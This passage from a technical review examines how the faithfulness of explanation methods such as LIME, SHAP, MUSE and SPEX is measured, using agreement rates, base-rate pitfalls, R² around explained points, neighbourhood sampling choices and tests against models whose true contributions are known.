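The text of the paper never gives 85% as a result. The number appears only in the tuning procedure, which adjusted MUSE's settings on a twentieth of the data and stopped if agreement there fell to 85% or below. Sullivan doesn't point to a specific result, but may have read the figure off the plot of agreement against conditions per rule, where the scale ends at 0.85. The figure may also come from an earlier workshop paper on the same depression data, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), which reported that MUSE's forerunner reached about 85% agreement when it divided the data into five neighbourhoods, and that LIME needed about 20.

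85% is not a ceiling for explanation methods in general. The conference version of the 2019 paper has six further plots for bail decisions and high-school graduation, five with scales that run to 0.88 or higher. Both papers also examine how large an explanation has to be to reach a given level of agreement. LIME's lower scores therefore come from comparisons at equal explanation size, and LIME might catch up if it could use more local models.

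The bigger problem for Sullivan's argument is that the 85% agreement rate is for a rule-based method. The comparison gives no rate for SHAP, and its rate for LIME is for a version nobody uses in practice. But other researchers have counted matches for LIME itself, so the conclusion that LIME fails the map rule doesn't depend on this experiment.

### Getting a label out of a LIME explanation

In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) trained black boxes on six public datasets and checked whether the explanation of each test prediction implied the label that the black box had given. They used LIME unmodified, with up to ten features per explanation. Their own method finds combinations of feature values that are strongly associated with one label, adds up the strength of the evidence for each label, and picks the label with the highest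 total.

The table shows their results for neural networks. "Random" is a baseline that uses randomly chosen features.

| Dataset | Labels | LIME | MUSE | Moradi and Samwald's method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | income above or below $50,000 | 84.0% | 88.2% | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Compas (defendants) | low, medium or high risk | 82.2% | 86.5% | 90.4% | 53.0% |
| Thyroid disease | sick or negative | 89.6% | 82.9% | 88.2% | 49.7% |
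| Questions | 50 question types | 85.9% | 75.4% | 92.5% | 51.3% |
| Film reviews | five levels of sentiment | 84.0% | 72.2% | 89.1% | 50.7% |
| Text messages | spam or not | 83.2% | 73.1% | 91.0% | 48.9% |

LIME's agreement was between 82% and 90%, and between 81% and 88% for two other types of black box on the first three datasets. MUSE beat LIME on only two of the six datasets, so its lead over LIME-DS on the depression records doesn't hold for every kind of data. As in the 2019 study, the paper's own method usually came first.

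These results are pointwise, since each explanation had to reproduce only the prediction it was made for. This should be the easiest version of the test, yet LIME's explanations failed it in roughly one case out of six. How many of these failures are due to LIME depends on how Moradi and Samwald turned each explanation into a label, which they don't describe.

There are at least two ways to get a prediction from a LIME explanation, and they can disagree. Suppose LIME explains the approval of an applicant with the surrogate 0.70 − 0.10z₁ − 0.05z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are switches for a short job history and a recent move. With both switches on, the surrogate outputs 0.55, which rounds to "approve". But LIME's explanation is the list of coefficients, and both count against approval. Someone who adds these up without the intercept gets −0.15 and concludes "reject". The first method tests the surrogate,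 and the second tests what a reader might conclude from the explanation. A full comparison is also harder on the question data, because LIME uses one surrogate per class and every question would need 50.

Moradi and Samwald also pooled LIME's explanations by listing, for each label, the features that appeared most often in the explanations of cases with that label. They then used these lists to label the data. Agreement on the three text datasets was about 60% with ten words per label and between 84% and 86% with 50. Explanation length made a larger difference here than the choice between LIME and MUSE did in the table.

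Moradi and Samwald (2020) found a similar pattern in a second study, on medical text, *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification*. They explained three types of classifier, including BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers. LIME matched 79% to 86% of the classifiers' individual predictions. For BioBERT, LIME needed an average of 5.5 words per explanation to reach 80% agreement, and beyond a certain length, extra words improved agreement little or not at all. An agreement rate for LIME therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many features LIME could use.

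In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) applied each LIME explanation to people other than the one it was written for. They were studying how a lender could explain its refusals honestly without revealing its whole model. The model was a set of if-then rules, and it refused anyone who met all the conditions of at least one rule. It was a black box only in that LIME used just its inputs and outputs.

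LIME can express the features of a table as conditions, such as "income below 5,000". Zhong and colleagues joined the conditions in each explanation with "and" and treated the result as a rule for refusing applicants. They then calculated the *false positive rate* on held-out data. This normally means the share of people the model did not refuse but the rules would have. The rate was 19.78% on a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO, 15.71% on German credit data, and 3.33% on a small set of loan applications. The small dataset had only about 96 test cases, so its 3.33% can be at most three people.

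The alternatives that Zhong and colleagues tested all had a rate of zero, which their design guarantees. Each explanation was a rule from the lender's model, in most versions with extra conditions added. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, it also refuses everyone in that group who is under 20.

Converting LIME explanations into "and" rules may account for some of LIME's errors. A LIME explanation assigns a weight to each condition, but an "and" rule treats all conditions alike and drops the intercept. An applicant could meet every condition in the rule and still get a different label from the surrogate than the rule predicts, because of features that the rule leaves out. Zhong and colleagues wrote that they had to "coerce" LIME into the comparison. Their results still show that people would often go wrong if they read a LIME explanation as a general policy, as a rejected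 applicant might well do.

### The missing count for SHAP

There seems to be no published count of this kind for SHAP. A pointwise count would be uninformative, because local accuracy guarantees that exact SHAP agrees with any black box on 100% of predictions.

The count becomes informative if the tester uses only the features that a reader sees. SHAP charts often show only the largest shares. Suppose the base value is 0.30, income adds 0.15, debt adds 0.10, and eight minor features each subtract 0.02. The full sum is 0.39, a refusal. A reader who sees only income and debt gets 0.55 and would expect an approval. Moradi and Samwald limited LIME to ten features in their experiments, and a fair comparison would limit SHAP to ten too.

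Zhong and colleagues left SHAP and other Shapley methods out of their test because, they argue, these methods return the importance of each feature for one person and don't describe how the model combines the features or treats anybody else. LIME's conditions already apply to anyone. A tester could also apply SHAP's sum to other people, but would first have to decide what its switches mean for them.

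The closest substitute is in *φ-Table* (2025), which uses SHAP to choose the most important features and then fits a new linear model to the black box's output using only those features. This measures how much of the black box's output a linear model can reproduce from the features SHAP selects. The study doesn't use the SHAP values after selecting the features, and it measures numerical fit instead of counting matching labels.

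*φ-Table* also shows why a good match may not settle which explanation is right. In each of 20 runs, the researchers refitted the linear model on 50 random resamples of the data. On a California housing dataset, the fit was moderate, but the coefficients changed more between resamples than on any other dataset tested. Linear models that match a black box about equally well can therefore differ in how much importance they assign to each feature.

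### When a constant answer scores 85%

Suppose a bank's model rejects 850 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that rejects everyone, without using any applicant's features, has an agreement rate of 85%, the same figure Sullivan cites for the best method. This is the *base-rate problem*, in which agreement can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation because one label is much more common than the other.

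If the black box rejects a share p of applicants and a surrogate rejects a share q at random, they agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of applicants on average. When p and q are both 0.85, that is 0.7225 + 0.0225, or 74.5%. A surrogate that rejects every applicant agrees with the black box on 85%. The table compares these two surrogates with one that uses the features.

| Surrogate | Rejections matched (of 850) | Approvals matched (of 150) | Agreement | Average of the two match rates |
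|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 850 | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| Rejects 85% at random | about 722 | about 23 | 74.5% | 50% |
| Uses the features | 730 | 120 | 85% | 83% |

The first and third surrogates have the same agreement rate, and both satisfy prob(map) with a threshold of 0.8, but only the third distinguishes approvals from rejections. The elimination rule would reveal this difference in many cases. For a surrogate that rejects everyone, all features are irrelevant, so it breaks the rule whenever removing some of a rejected applicant's features changes the model's decision to an approval.

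None of the studies above rules this problem out. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how many people the network labelled as depressed, so readers can't tell from the paper how much better MUSE's 80% is than a constant answer. When no rule covers a person, MUSE assigns the label that the network most often gave to the uncovered people in the training data. A MUSE explanation with no rules would therefore match the network about as often as the network gives its most common label.

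Moradi and Samwald included a baseline of random features, which differs from always giving the same label. It drew features separately for each label, from cases that had that label, so it still contained some information about the labels. That may be why it reached 51% on the question data, where picking one of the 50 types at random would succeed about 2% of the time. A constant answer can be much harder to beat. In the public collection of text messages they used, about 87% of messages are not spam. If their classifier labelled messages in roughly that proportion, and they didn't rebalance the data, always answering "not spam" would have matched it about 87% of the time, compared with 83.2% for LIME. In the census data, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, so LIME's 84% is probably better than a constant answer, but by much less than its lead over the random baseline's 56% suggests.

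The false positive rate in Zhong and colleagues' study has the opposite weakness. It doesn't count the refusals that an explanation misses, so an explanation that never applies to anyone would have a perfect rate of zero. A surrogate that refuses everyone would have the worst possible rate, 100%.

The simplest remedy is to report a match rate for each label, as in the loan table. Moradi and Samwald's formula for pooled explanations calculates this rate by dividing the matches for a label by the number of cases to which the black box gave that label. But they publish only one combined figure per dataset, so readers can't see whether the match rate was lower for rare labels.

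Testers can also balance the test cases. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) reports the share of test points in each class next to its fidelity scores. That share was close to 50%, so a surrogate that always predicted the same class would have matched about half the labels. The study's scores for its own method can't be compared with its scores for LIME, because it counts matching labels for its own method and measures numerical fit for LIME. LIME's surrogates accounted for 21.7% of the variation in an image classifier's probabilities.

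Some recent work compares probabilities for every method instead of counting matching labels. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, uses a distance that is zero when the surrogate and the black box give every class the same probability. This distinguishes small errors from large ones, but it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. If almost all of a black box's probabilities lie between 0.8 and 0.9, a surrogate that always outputs 0.85 will almost never be off by more than 0.05. Correcting for that requires what Burger calls a skill score, which compares the surrogate with a reference predictor such as a constant.

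## Measuring the fit around a single prediction

R², a standard statistic from regression, makes the correction for constant answers that counting matching labels lacks. Testers usually apply it to one explained case at a time:

1. Generate new inputs near the case, or collect real ones.
2. Run the black box and the surrogate on every input.
3. Square the difference between the two scores, and average the squares.

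The average of the squared gaps is the *mean squared error* (MSE), which estimates the neighbourhood-fidelity that Plumb and colleagues defined. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the scores, so an MSE of 0.01 means a typical gap of about 0.1. The inputs should be new, because a surrogate can fit the quirks of the inputs it learned from.

R² compares the surrogate's squared error with that of a constant:

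R² = 1 − Σ[b(x′) − e(x′)]² / Σ[b(x′) − b̄]²

Here b̄ is the black box's average score over the test inputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting b̄. If the surrogate does worse than that, R² is negative and has no lower limit.

For the loan model, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. They average ¼, and their squared distances from ¼ add up to ¾. The equal-weight LIME-style fit is off by ¼ on all four outputs, so its squared errors add up to ¼ and its R² is 2/3. SHAP is off by ½ on two of them, so its squared errors add up to ½ and its R² is 1/3.

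The result depends heavily on which applicants the tester includes. The table also includes the surrogate −1 + z₁ + z₂, which the LIME-style fit approaches as its width narrows.

| Surrogate | R² on (1,1) and its two neighbours | R² on all four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-style, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| LIME-style, very narrow width | 1 | −0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The narrow fit is perfect on three applicants, and adding the fourth makes it worse than a constant.

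### What an average over the neighbourhood hides

In Burger's experiment with two crescents of points, the surrogates fitted worst close to the explained points, where few of the test inputs fell. Burger made these inputs by adding random noise to the explained point, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, then sorted them by distance from that point. The last column is a skill score, explained below.

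| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | MSE | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall MSE is the average of the three regional values, weighted by the shares. The closest region contributes 0.043 × 0.1094, or about 0.005, to the total of 0.0536. Even if the surrogate matched the network perfectly there, the overall MSE would still be about 0.049, so it barely reflects how good the fit is where the explanation matters most. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

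More features make the problem far worse. With ten features instead of two and the same noise, fewer than two test inputs in a billion would land within 0.3 of the explained point.

*Target-Model Skill* compares a surrogate's error with that of a stated reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (MSE of the surrogate) / (MSE of the reference)

As with R², 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the reference. The two measures are identical if the reference is the black box's average over the test inputs. Burger used the network's average probability over the inputs used for fitting, which is a slightly different constant. Over the whole neighbourhood, the surrogates' error was about three quarters lower than that constant's, but close to the explained points it was only about a quarter lower. R² for the closest region alone would be no higher than 0.258, because a region's own average fits it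 at least as well as a constant taken from a wider area.

Burger fitted a second set of surrogates to the network's probabilities to test whether the first set did badly because it learned from yes-or-no labels. The error close to the points was almost the same, 0.1093.

Another explanation is possible because Burger fitted the surrogates to inputs with the same wide spread and did not use LIME's distance weights. Nearby inputs therefore had little influence on either the fit or the score, so the experiment doesn't show how well LIME itself fits close to the point it explains.

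### How far away to sample, and from what

The sampling distance also affects which features an explanation names. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three to split the data into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the label in each group. They trained a random forest on this data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group.

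At its default sampling distance, LIME mostly selected the features that split the data into groups, even in groups where other features determined the label. When Zhang and colleagues cut the distance to a tenth for one such point, LIME selected the three features that mattered inside the group. Both results correctly describe the data, but at different scales. The researchers knew the rules that produced the data but not what the forest had learned, so some of LIME's apparent errors may be errors in the forest.

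Narrowing the width doesn't always help. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset and found that with a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. LIME draws its copies first and then weights them by distance. When the width is very narrow, every copy except the original input has almost no weight, so the regression has nothing left to fit. The narrow loan surrogate avoids this only because it has no penalty on its coefficients. Even a small penalty would push both coefficients to zero as the weights vanish.

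Their remedy, S-LIME, draws copies at the intended distance from the start. For a photograph, it darkens patches slightly instead of blacking them out. The table shows R² for some of the models they tested, with the width that gave each method its highest average.

| Black box | Data | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image network | Handwritten digits | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| VGG16, an image network | Handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
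| Deep network (ResNet) | Engine-noise time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Small neural network | Compas (defendants) | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | Compas (defendants) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Forests gain little because their output is flat between sudden jumps, so tiny changes to an input usually have no effect. Gaudel and colleagues point out that S-LIME can't explain text models, since it needs inputs that can vary continuously. Some of S-LIME's advantage comes from its ability to use very small neighbourhoods, where any smooth function is nearly a straight line. A high R² there doesn't imply a good match farther out. No single width suits every case. For three inputs to one deep network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

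Burger used the Adult census data to test the effect of the source of the samples. The black box was a random forest that used six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger explained its predictions for 250 people, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data.

Standard LIME altered each feature separately, adding noise to numerical values and drawing categories according to their frequency in the whole training set, so it could produce impossible combinations, such as a husband listed as unmarried. *Joint resampling* kept combinations intact by drawing complete records from the 150 training cases most similar to the person. Both methods then used LIME's weighting and regression to produce the surrogate. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 most similar people in the held-out test data.

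| Source of the samples | MSE on similar people | Average gap for the explained person | Top feature differs from joint resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resampling | 0.00642 | 0.043 | n/a |
| Joint resampling, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| The same records, with all features shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
| Standard LIME | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

Standard LIME's typical gap was about 13 percentage points, versus 8 for joint resampling, and its average error was higher in all ten splits. The two methods also nearly always ranked different features first. Chance explains little of this disagreement, because drawing a second set of records in the same way changed the top feature in only 8% of cases.

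The design doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, because standard LIME samples from farther away, draws on the whole population and breaks up combinations of features all at once. Shuffling records among similar people also breaks up combinations, but it barely raised the error, so lost combinations are probably not the main cause. Burger did not vary distance and population separately.

The choice of test inputs also favours joint resampling. Its surrogates were trained on real people similar to the one whose prediction was being explained, and Burger tested them on more such people. Standard LIME might do better on the wider range of inputs it was trained on. Burger's test inputs suit a rejected applicant who wants to know how the model treats people like them, but they are less suitable for someone who wants to know what the model would do after a large change. The 90% also doesn't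 show which top feature is right, since the shuffled records changed the top feature in a fifth of cases with almost no effect on the error.

Added noise can also create copies with impossible values. In a separate test on five numerical features from the same census data, including capital gains and losses, 73% of the copies had a value outside its physical limits. Someone with neither gains nor losses has a zero for both, and symmetric noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one of the two is negative in three copies out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did not lower the share of impossible copies. But in the six-feature comparison, only 0.2% of standard LIME's copies were impossible, so impossible copies can't explain its larger error in that comparison.

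### Agreement at the point and agreement around it

The tests so far concern LIME or surrogates like it. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built a toolkit called LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework) that scores both LIME and SHAP. It measures agreement at the explained point separately from agreement around it:

- *Local concordance* is 1 minus the gap between the two scores at the explained point, with a minimum of zero. The surrogate may use only the K features that the reader sees.
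- *Local fidelity* compares the two models' labels on random inputs around the point. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's positive labels that are right with the share of the black box's positive labels that it finds.

To apply a SHAP explanation to new inputs, Amparore and colleagues converted it into a linear function of the original features. Each feature's slope is its SHAP value divided by the distance between the feature's value and its background value:

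wᵢ = φᵢ / (xᵢ − μᵢ)

If an applicant's debt is 2,000 below the background value and adds 0.10 to the score, the slope is −0.05 per extra 1,000 of debt. With all features included, the linear function with these slopes matches the black box's score at x. Its values between x and the background are assumed, since SHAP never tests intermediate values. The slopes are also unreliable when a feature is close to its background value. If a forest's output jumps between two nearly equal incomes, the formula divides a sizeable SHAP value by a tiny difference and gives income an enormous slope.

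In the worked example, a random forest used ten features to predict whether someone was a frequent caffeine user, and it gave one person a probability of 0.72. The explanations could show four features.

| Method | Local concordance | Local fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.762 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.375 |

SHAP matched the model better than LIME at the point being explained, but much worse around it. Its match at the point was still imperfect, because its base value and four largest shares added up to 0.67, which left out the 0.05 contributed by the other six features.

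The low fidelity is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. Amparore and colleagues drew the test inputs from the same kind of neighbourhood that LIME uses for fitting, which they acknowledge favours LIME. Converting SHAP values to slopes also adds errors that are not part of SHAP itself. In the same example, SHAP's linear function was better than LIME's at showing how to change the person's features to reach the forest's cut-off.

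They then compared six types of black box on the caffeine data. LIME's fidelity was high only for linear models, logistic models and random forests. Both methods had poor fidelity for neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that can draw curved boundaries). Showing more features raised SHAP's concordance but barely improved fidelity. SHAP's concordance was also limited on three datasets with 15 to 279 features. When there are too many combinations of features to try, SHAP's software samples them. A short explanation also leaves out more of the total when there are more features.

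### Surrogates that can bend

If a straight line fits badly, researchers can widen or narrow the neighbourhood, or replace the line. Two recent methods replace the line and leave the rest of LIME's procedure largely unchanged.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used a surrogate made of connected straight pieces. Its building block is a hinge, a function that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. For example, a hinge can express that income matters only above 5,000. The method can also multiply hinges to represent interactions. For the loan model, the product z₁z₂ matches all four outputs exactly.

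Their method, HF-LIME, also changes the sampling by drawing inputs directly from the intended neighbourhood. An earlier method called LEMON samples the same way but uses a linear surrogate, so comparing both methods with LIME separates the effect of the sampling from that of the bending surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues tested all three on five datasets with three kinds of black box and six widths, using 50,000 new inputs to calculate each RMSE. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's, or 65% lower than LIME's. Better sampling therefore reduced the error more than the bending surrogate did.

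Some of LIME's errors in this comparison are suspiciously large. At its default width, LIME's RMSE for a neural network on breast cancer data was 0.985, whereas a surrogate that always predicted ½ could not have an RMSE above 0.5 on probabilities. A least-squares fit can't do worse than a constant on its own weighted samples, so LIME must have been fitted on very different inputs from those in the test. The 65% therefore measures the mismatch between LIME's samples and the test region as well as any weakness of linear surrogates. The comparison with LEMON is fairer, and there HF-LIME did not always have the lower error. In the breast cancer case, its RMSE was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

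*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a tree. An ordinary decision tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 5,000, and its output jumps at each threshold. A neural decision tree turns the jumps into smooth slopes, which lets training adjust all the thresholds together. The method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to LIME's weighted copies and then tunes the smooth version to reduce the same weighted squared error.

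They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. The table gives R² for five of them. It also gives stability, the average similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs. A stability of 1 means the features keep the same relative weights.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
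| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, Ames housing, the linear surrogate already fitted well, and a tree has to approximate a slope with a series of steps. On California housing, an ordinary tree achieved most of the neural tree's gain over the linear surrogate.

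The drawback is that the explanation is harder to read and changes more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation can be useful because it raises the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation. That helps someone who runs the method many times and keeps the best result, but not a rejected applicant who receives only one explanation.

A linear surrogate describes its whole region with one number per feature. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that people can still follow a neural tree from its first question to an answer. With smooth thresholds, however, the output blends several answers, so a single path doesn't fully account for it. Both teams also let users reduce the new surrogate to a list of feature scores. The R² of 0.960 was measured on the complete tree, and readers can't reproduce the tree's predictions from the list alone. Neither team tested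 whether people understood the new explanations.

### Scoring LIME and SHAP on masked text

SHAP values can be tested without converting them to slopes if the test inputs are copies of the original input with some features switched off. A tester can draw random settings of the switches z, run the black box on the corresponding copies, and compare its outputs with φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ. For text, switching off a word usually means *masking* it (replacing it with a placeholder). LIME's surrogate uses the same switches, so the same test works for both methods.

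*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models, using 10,000 random masks per text that each hid half the text on average. For film reviews, the output was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. For two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, it was how readily a small Llama model would still produce its original answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and adding. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the film reviews.

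Their own method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), adds terms for groups of words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only together, but a surrogate with one number per word has to credit each separately. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra word, so SPEX can't try them all. It assumes that only a few groups matter and finds them by choosing its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.

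The table shows average R².

| Text | LIME | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8 to 15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32 to 63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024 to 2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8 to 15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64 to 127 sentences | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 256 to 511 words | 0.43 | −5.29 | 0.48 |

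For most of these texts, SHAP's surrogate fit the model's outputs worse than a constant did. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Shapley values have to add up to the output for the complete text but don't have to fit the outputs for half-masked ones. SHAP's regression gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or almost none of the words, but almost all the test masks for a long text fall in between.

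The effect can be severe even when the Shapley values are exact. Suppose a larger version of the loan model approves only applicants who meet all three of its conditions. If the reference applicant meets none of them, SHAP gives each condition a third of the credit. Over all eight settings of the switches, SHAP's surrogate has an R² of about −0.90, although the best linear surrogate would reach 0.43. With ten conditions, SHAP's R² is about −280, because the model refuses nearly every copy while SHAP's surrogate gives a typical copy, with five conditions met, a score of ½.

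Kang and colleagues had to estimate the Shapley values for long texts, so sampling error may have contributed to the −17.31. That figure is also an average over only 20 reviews, and because the score has no lower limit, a few terrible fits can dominate the average. The test is fair for someone who wants to use SHAP's sum to predict outputs for arbitrary masked texts, but it provides little evidence about whether the values divide up the original prediction correctly.

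LIME's results are easier to interpret because Kang and colleagues also fitted a linear surrogate with equal weight on all masks. The test weights masks the same way, so this surrogate should score close to the best that any linear surrogate can. LIME was within 0.02 of it in all but one group of texts, so most of what LIME missed was due to interactions. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, R² rose from 0.38 to 0.63 when pairs of sentences could interact, to 0.77 with groups of three, and to 0.84 with groups of four.

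In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that the form of the surrogate limits the fit. As they trained on more masked copies, the R² of a linear surrogate levelled off, while that of a surrogate with interactions kept rising. They also noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Their method uses this pattern by fitting a collection of decision trees to the model's outputs on the masked copies and reading the important groups off the trees. It matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth as many runs of the language model. SPEX needs 16,000 to 43,000 runs for a single text.

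The better fit comes with much longer explanations. SPEX used an average of 370 terms to get a perfect score on the shortest film reviews, which had at most 15 words. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to keep its accuracy on longer reviews and on captioned images. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than one number per feature.

Kang and colleagues checked the groups against human judgment on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than the other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much this check can establish, because SPEX's output describes combinations of sentences and the annotators' flat list doesn't show how the model combined them.

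## Testing on models whose workings are known

Annotators can mark the sentences needed to answer a question, but they can't see which ones a language model used. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal this either, because a surrogate can agree with a model on every record while using a different feature.

To check the reasons an explanation gives, a tester needs a model whose workings are already known. Testers usually run LIME or SHAP on a model that people can read, such as a short formula, and compare the explanation with the formula. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This makes LIME unnecessary for understanding such a model, but it also means the model can serve as an answer key.

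### The ten-word test in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label product reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to using at most ten words for any one review. They therefore knew which words mattered to each prediction, and called these the gold features. They allowed each explanation ten words as well, and scored it by *recall*, the share of the gold features it included.

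LIME's average recall was above 90% for both logistic regressions and decision trees, on book reviews and on DVD reviews. A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions. Removing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output, so the greedy method had little basis for choosing which word to remove.

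Recall doesn't penalise wrong additions. If a tree used four words, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The test also ignores weights and signs, so an explanation could present a word that counted against a review as counting in its favour without lowering its score. The setting suited LIME, because the classifiers worked with words and LIME switches words on and off. The test did not cover SHAP, which did not exist yet.

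### Comparing each contribution with the true one

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, compared the size and sign of every contribution. Their models add up separate parts, called effects:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)

Each effect uses only some of the features and can be as complicated as the tester likes. Its value for a given input is its true contribution.

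An effect in a model may involve several features, but LIME and SHAP give each feature its own number. Suppose a loan score is the sum of a savings effect, worth 3 for one applicant, and a joint effect of income and debt, worth 4. The matching algorithm, MatchEffects, links every effect in the model to every item in the explanation that shares a feature with it, then adds up the contributions within each linked group. The tester compares the explanation's number for savings with 3, and the sum of its numbers for income and debt with 4. An explanation that gives income 10 and debt −6 therefore counts as matching the joint effect exactly, because the two numbers sum to 4.

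The comparison gets coarser as more features interact. In the two-feature loan model, income and debt form a single effect, so any explanation with the right total counts as perfect. Carmichael and Scheirer flag such cases with a second score, which rates the match itself. For each link, it divides the number of features the two linked effects share by the number of distinct features in both combined. Both links in the loan model score ½, and so does the match as a whole. A score of 1 would mean that the explanation and the model had the same effects.

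Carmichael and Scheirer converted the SHAP and LIME outputs before comparing them with the true contributions. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average over background data, so they added the average true contribution back. LIME returns slopes, so they multiplied each slope by the feature's value.

The table shows the average error on real data as the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The curve models sum smooth curves, and the additive networks sum the outputs of small neural networks.

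| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Additive network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Compas (defendants) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Compas (defendants) | Additive network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit risk) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit risk) | Additive network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

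Carmichael and Scheirer also examined each method's worst explanation of the Boston curve model, reasoning that in high-stakes uses a method is only as good as its worst explanation. LIME's worst explanation gave several of the largest effects the wrong sign, so something that raised the predicted price appeared to lower it, or the reverse. SHAP's worst explanation was still fairly accurate.

One of the Boston variables is based on the share of Black residents in each town. LIME recovered this variable's average contribution to the network's predictions but not how the contribution varied between towns. LIME's typical error was about three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, while SHAP's was about an eighth of that range. LIME could have badly misled someone auditing the model for racial bias.

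SHAP's near-perfect scores are largely due to the test's design. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its parts. For each effect in the model, the values of the features involved add up to the effect's contribution minus its background average, and all other features get zero. Adding the background average to that total gives the true contribution. Exact marginal SHAP values would therefore have zero error on every model of this kind, provided the same background data are used throughout. The test measures how accurately SHAP's software estimates those values, but it can't show whether SHAP divides credit sensibly among the features in an interaction.

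The conversion may also explain some of LIME's wrong signs. Suppose age adds (age − 40)²/100 to a score. For a 30-year-old the contribution is +1, but the curve's slope there is −0.2. A LIME surrogate that fits the curve perfectly near 30 has that slope, and multiplying it by 30 gives −6, so the test would record a wrong sign even though the surrogate is correct near 30.

Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas. SHAP explained 91% of them and LIME only 39%, mainly because LIME's perturbations included values for which a formula had no valid output, such as the logarithm of a negative number. Errors generally grew with the number of features and interactions. Because LIME could explain only the simpler of the larger formulas, its errors seemed to shrink as features were added.

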